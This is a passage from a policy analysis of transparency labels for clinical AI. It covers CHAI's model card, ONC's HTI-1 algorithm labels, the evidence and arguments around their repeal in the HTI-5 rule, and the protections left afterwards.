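Stephen Gilbert and colleagues discussed layered cards in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. A layered card has a short top layer that readers can open for more detail, so it could serve several kinds of reader. For Aidoc's product, a doctor might first see what an alert means and how often alerts are correct, while a purchasing committee could open the full test results. But layers would not supply missing evidence, and someone would still have to decide which facts everyone should see first.

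General-purpose models are harder to describe in any of these formats. A large language model might summarize notes in one hospital and answer patients' questions in another, so it has no single patient population or accuracy figure. CHAI excludes such models from the card unless a developer has built them into a product with a particular use. This keeps the card manageable, but the product's results could go out of date if the supplier changes the underlying model. The instructions require the card to list the model's version, so a buyer can at least notice the change.

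### Who writes the standard

Critics objected to the coalition's influence before it released the card. In June 2024, Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against handing responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a role in its governance. At the time, Micky Tripathi, the head of ONC, and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA were nonvoting members of CHAI's board. Both resigned in July, three months before the coalition showed the card publicly.

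Attacks on the coalition grew sharper under the Trump administration. In October 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused large technology companies and hospital systems of using it to hold back startups. In the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they claimed that the Biden administration had given CHAI "the power to regulate." Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised the article and warned of a "regulatory cartel," according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the dispute.

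Anderson replied that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role" and that its frameworks reflect a consensus among its members. He is right about its legal powers, and even O'Neill stressed to Politico that the group had no regulatory authority. In their article, the officials attack the planned testing laboratories and do not mention the model card. The card is also only a small barrier for startups, since the registry is free and open to nonmembers.

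There is still a conflict of interest. Companies that sell AI helped decide what sellers should disclose, and they left themselves free to choose the performance measures. According to Orr-Ewing's presentation, vendors will share "as much as possible without compromising IP" (intellectual property). Hospitals also took part in the drafting, and they have good reason to want more disclosure. But a group led by buyers might well have insisted on the share of alerts that are correct, which is easy for a vendor to report and can make a product look much worse.

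### How the card compares with a food label

The card is voluntary, so a vendor with poor results can decline to publish one. Its uniform headings and CHAI's machine-readable version should make it easier to display products side by side, but as with HTI-1, the figures may not be comparable. Most of the other entries are prose, and several of the longest in Aidoc's card describe company procedures.

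The card is better than HTI-1 at reaching people when they are choosing a product. CHAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that anyone can see what vendors submit to the registry, so a hospital can read a card before it contacts the seller. However, a doctor who receives an alert months later may never see the card. Public access also lets outsiders spot weak evidence, such as the small number of errors behind Aidoc's fairness result. They cannot check the accuracy figures without the software and their own test scans.

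## Who used the labels, and why the mandate was repealed

Anyone can open a card in CHAI's registry, but the federal labels sit inside each hospital's record software, where outsiders can't see who reads them. This mattered because one of ONC's main arguments when it proposed to repeal the requirement in December 2025 was that nobody seemed to be using the labels.

### What is known about use

In its December 2025 proposal, ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute since the labels first reached hospitals at the start of that year. It also knew of no public evidence that the labels had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

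ONC cited no survey of hospitals and did not describe how it had looked for evidence. It based its claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the labels on a letter dated 16 April 2025 from the EHR Association, the vendors' trade group. The labels had been compulsory for less than four months at that point, and the association had been objecting to the requirement since 2023. ONC quoted no usage figures from vendors, although they are well placed to know what their customers click on.

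Such figures can be collected. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cited vendors' own test reports for 2024 to show that clinicians routinely use a function for reconciling a patient's records from different sources. Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, and clinicians using Oracle's software had rejected 2.69 million outside medication entries a month. ONC gave no comparable number for the labels, but that doesn't show that nobody viewed them.

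AMIA (2026), an association of more than 6,000 specialists in health data, asked ONC what literature review or evaluation method supported its conclusion. It told ONC that health systems request and review model cards from current and prospective vendors when they consider buying AI. It added that its physician members had repeatedly said they would not trust a tool unless they could at least check how its developer had trained it, even if they did not always look. These accounts are useful because they come from people close to the decisions, but neither AMIA nor ONC had a count of how many committees read a federal label or changed a decision because of one. Neither cited a study of how completely vendors had filled in the 31 entries.

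*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey to examine how hospitals handled predictive tools before the labels arrived. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and 79% of those used models from their record vendor, so about half of all hospitals had the kind of tool that HTI-1 would soon cover. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Many of the hospitals that did not test would have had little information about their models beyond what the vendor provided.

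Several surveys and inquiries show that people wanted this information. AMIA cited a February 2025 American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said it was useful to have information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, cited other surveys and inquiries in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) opposing the repeal. In March 2025, CHAI collected more than 150 responses from its members, about 90% of whom rated transparency as important. The respondents included technology companies and academics as well as health systems, and all belonged to a group that promotes model cards.

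Bonta also drew on his own office's inquiry, which began in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how the vendors had built them. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking internally whether this affected bias. The letter doesn't give the number of hospitals. Because the inquiry began before the rule existed, it is evidence of a need for labels rather than of their use.

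Bonta appears to have been mistaken when he wrote that CHAI had "deployed applied model cards in 36 health systems" later in 2025. That would have been much stronger evidence, but the March 2025 announcement he cited lists 36 organizations that supported the card, and only 12 of them were health systems.

Eight months after the requirement began, more than 100 organizations were still running the original version of Epic's sepsis model, about three years after the better version came out. This is the one hint about whether the labels changed what hospitals used, and it fits ONC's view that disclosure had not driven out weak algorithms. It isn't conclusive, because replacing a model takes staff time and local testing, and a hospital could have read the label and decided to wait.

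### ONC's reasons and the replies to them

ONC first justified the repeal by citing a change in presidential policy. When it issued HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI safety. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered agencies to review rules that stemmed from the AI order. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the labels more than six months before the AI order, but said that many of its assumptions and aims matched the order's. Bonta replied that an executive order cannot by itself justify repealing a regulation. He cited federal court decisions holding that agencies must still give adequate reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs federal rulemaking.

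The first of ONC's four practical reasons was that clinicians did not use the labels. AMIA answered that the labels are mostly meant to help health systems evaluate tools through their AI governance process and decide what to teach staff, not to help clinicians at the bedside. This is a good answer on clinicians, whose low use would be expected anyway because HTI-1 let hospitals restrict the labels to selected users. But ONC had also found no evidence that administrators used the labels, and AMIA's general account of how committees work is only partial evidence that they did.

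Bonta argued that if some clinicians found the labels hard to use, ONC should revise them. ONC could, for example, have required labels to state the share of alerts that are correct, which is more useful to a nurse than a description of the training data. The proposal did not consider a shorter or clearer label.

ONC's second reason was that hospitals were not seeing the expected benefits. In 2023, it had predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models, and had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis detection alone. It now concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable. AMIA considered this conclusion premature after less than a year. The timing weakens ONC's argument, since a hospital might need that long just to choose and install a new tool. But supporters of the labels could not show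 that any of the projected savings had occurred.

One of Bonta's examples, a 2019 study in *Science*, better shows what a label could achieve. The study examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care, with healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. HTI-1 requires vendors to disclose what value a tool produces, so a committee that saw "predicted cost" on a label would have had reason to ask whether cost was the right measure.

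A label would have helped less with his example from the University of California, San Francisco. An algorithm there predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots, and poor and marginalized patients were double-booked more often. Even accurate predictions could cause that harm, because the problem lies partly in how the clinic uses them. A vendor's list of cautioned uses might have included double-booking, but only if the vendor had thought of the risk.

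ONC's third reason was unequal treatment. Certified vendors had to document their tools, while other technology companies selling similar products did not. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable." The complaint was accurate, and ONC agreed that its limited legal authority kept it from treating similar products alike. Bonta replied that certified software is so widespread that ONC's standards influence the whole industry, and that ONC should not lower them to match the "lowest common denominator." Repeal treats the companies equally, but it leaves hospitals with less information from the suppliers they use most.

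The fourth reason was that the requirements were a burden and held back innovation, and ONC again relied on what developers had told it. AMIA pointed out that vendors had already built the labels, so the remaining work was mostly maintenance. That is a fair point about existing products, but vendors would have needed to write new entries for each new tool. Bonta added that repeal would move some of the burden to hospitals, which still have to find out what is in their tools to comply with other laws.

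### From proposal to final rule

ONC had proposed removing 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements it had planned to drop. It also delayed its decisions on the rules against information blocking, which is obstructing the exchange of patient data, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It made no similar concession on the AI labels.

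A large majority of the public comments on the labels opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule. Some commenters argued, as AMIA had, that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal, maintaining that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, a reason that was not among the four practical ones in its proposal. Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling."

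The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. It also approved of ONC dropping or deferring some proposals that had worried its members. Its statement did not mention model cards.

HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure is easy to misread. It is the present value of annual savings that continue forever. Pennic reports savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, discounted at 7%, which means that each year's savings count for less the further away they are. The value today of such a stream is the annual amount divided by the discount rate:

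$$\frac{\$108.1\text{ million}}{0.07} \approx \$1.54\text{ billion}$$

This is close to the official total, which covers all the criteria that HTI-5 removes or revises, not just the AI labels, which are only part of one revised criterion. The savings go mainly to software developers. ONC expects hospitals to gain indirectly, and argued in the final rule that cheaper certification would bring in more competitors and give healthcare providers more choice.

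### What ends and what stays

HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the decision support criterion for revision rather than removal. Most of what the proposal left in place concerns the software's basic functions.

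| Requirement for certified software or its vendor | What happens under HTI-5 |
|---|---|
| Let hospitals switch on rule-based and predictive tools | Stays, though ONC proposed to narrow the types of patient data that predictive tools must be able to use |
| Let clinicians give feedback on rule-based alerts | Stays, as proposed |
| Provide the 31 attributes for predictive tools | Ends |
| Provide the 13 attributes for rule-based tools | Ends |
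| Let selected users view and edit the entries | Ends |
| Manage the risks of predictive tools and publish a summary | Ends |
| Keep the attributes and risk practices up to date | Ends |

The complaint behind the narrower data requirement is easier to sympathize with. HTI-1 required certified software to support predictive tools that used any item in a national data standard, even a patient's type of phone number, which few models would need. ONC proposed to limit the requirement to the main clinical data and a few other categories, including doctors' notes.

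The repeal also removes the four pre-HTI-1 attributes for rule-based tools. Under HTI-5, a vendor no longer has to tell a doctor which guideline an alert comes from.

Vendors can keep their labels. AMIA warned, however, that vendors could charge extra for functions that certification no longer requires, and that smaller hospitals might not be able to afford them.

### What protection remains

The FDA still reviews predictive tools that count as medical devices, such as Aidoc's, but many tools built into record systems fall outside that review. AMIA noted that 2026 FDA guidance narrows the agency's oversight of decision support software in certain areas. In those areas, the FDA is less likely to fill the gap ONC is leaving.

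The federal nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers more tools but addresses only discrimination, so it does little about a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone. Healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, but the vendor usually has that information. HTI-1 made vendors list several of these inputs, and Bonta argued that compliance would be much harder without that list. Nonalgorithmic considers the Section 1557 rule the only federal protection left for many tools inside record systems.

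State law can cover some of the same conduct. In early 2025, Bonta's office advised that healthcare companies could violate California law if they used AI to draft patient notes containing false information, or to double-book patients whom a model classifies as the "type of person" likely to miss an appointment. In 2024, Texas's attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. These laws can punish deception or discrimination, but investigations usually begin after a product is already in use, so they are a weak substitute for giving a purchasing committee the facts beforehand.

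Contracts could replace more of what HTI-5 removes. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require new information with every model update. A contract could also improve on the federal label by specifying the accuracy measures and covering start-ups that HTI-1 exempted. But each hospital would have to negotiate its own terms, and small rural hospitals, which may also be the least likely to test their tools, have much less bargaining power with a large record vendor than major health systems do.

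CHAI's card gives those hospitals a ready-made list of questions for vendors, who can decline to answer. CHAI's registry, which collects model cards in one place, could also make products easier to compare. AMIA told ONC that public or centralized collections of model cards would make reviews more efficient than searching for the same facts in several places.

Hospitals will also have to monitor the tools themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to record how often staff override alerts or reverse a tool's output, and illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, which means the reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. HTI-1 was not written for that kind of program, and a label completed before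 the pilot began could not have included these results. The approval figures came from government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.
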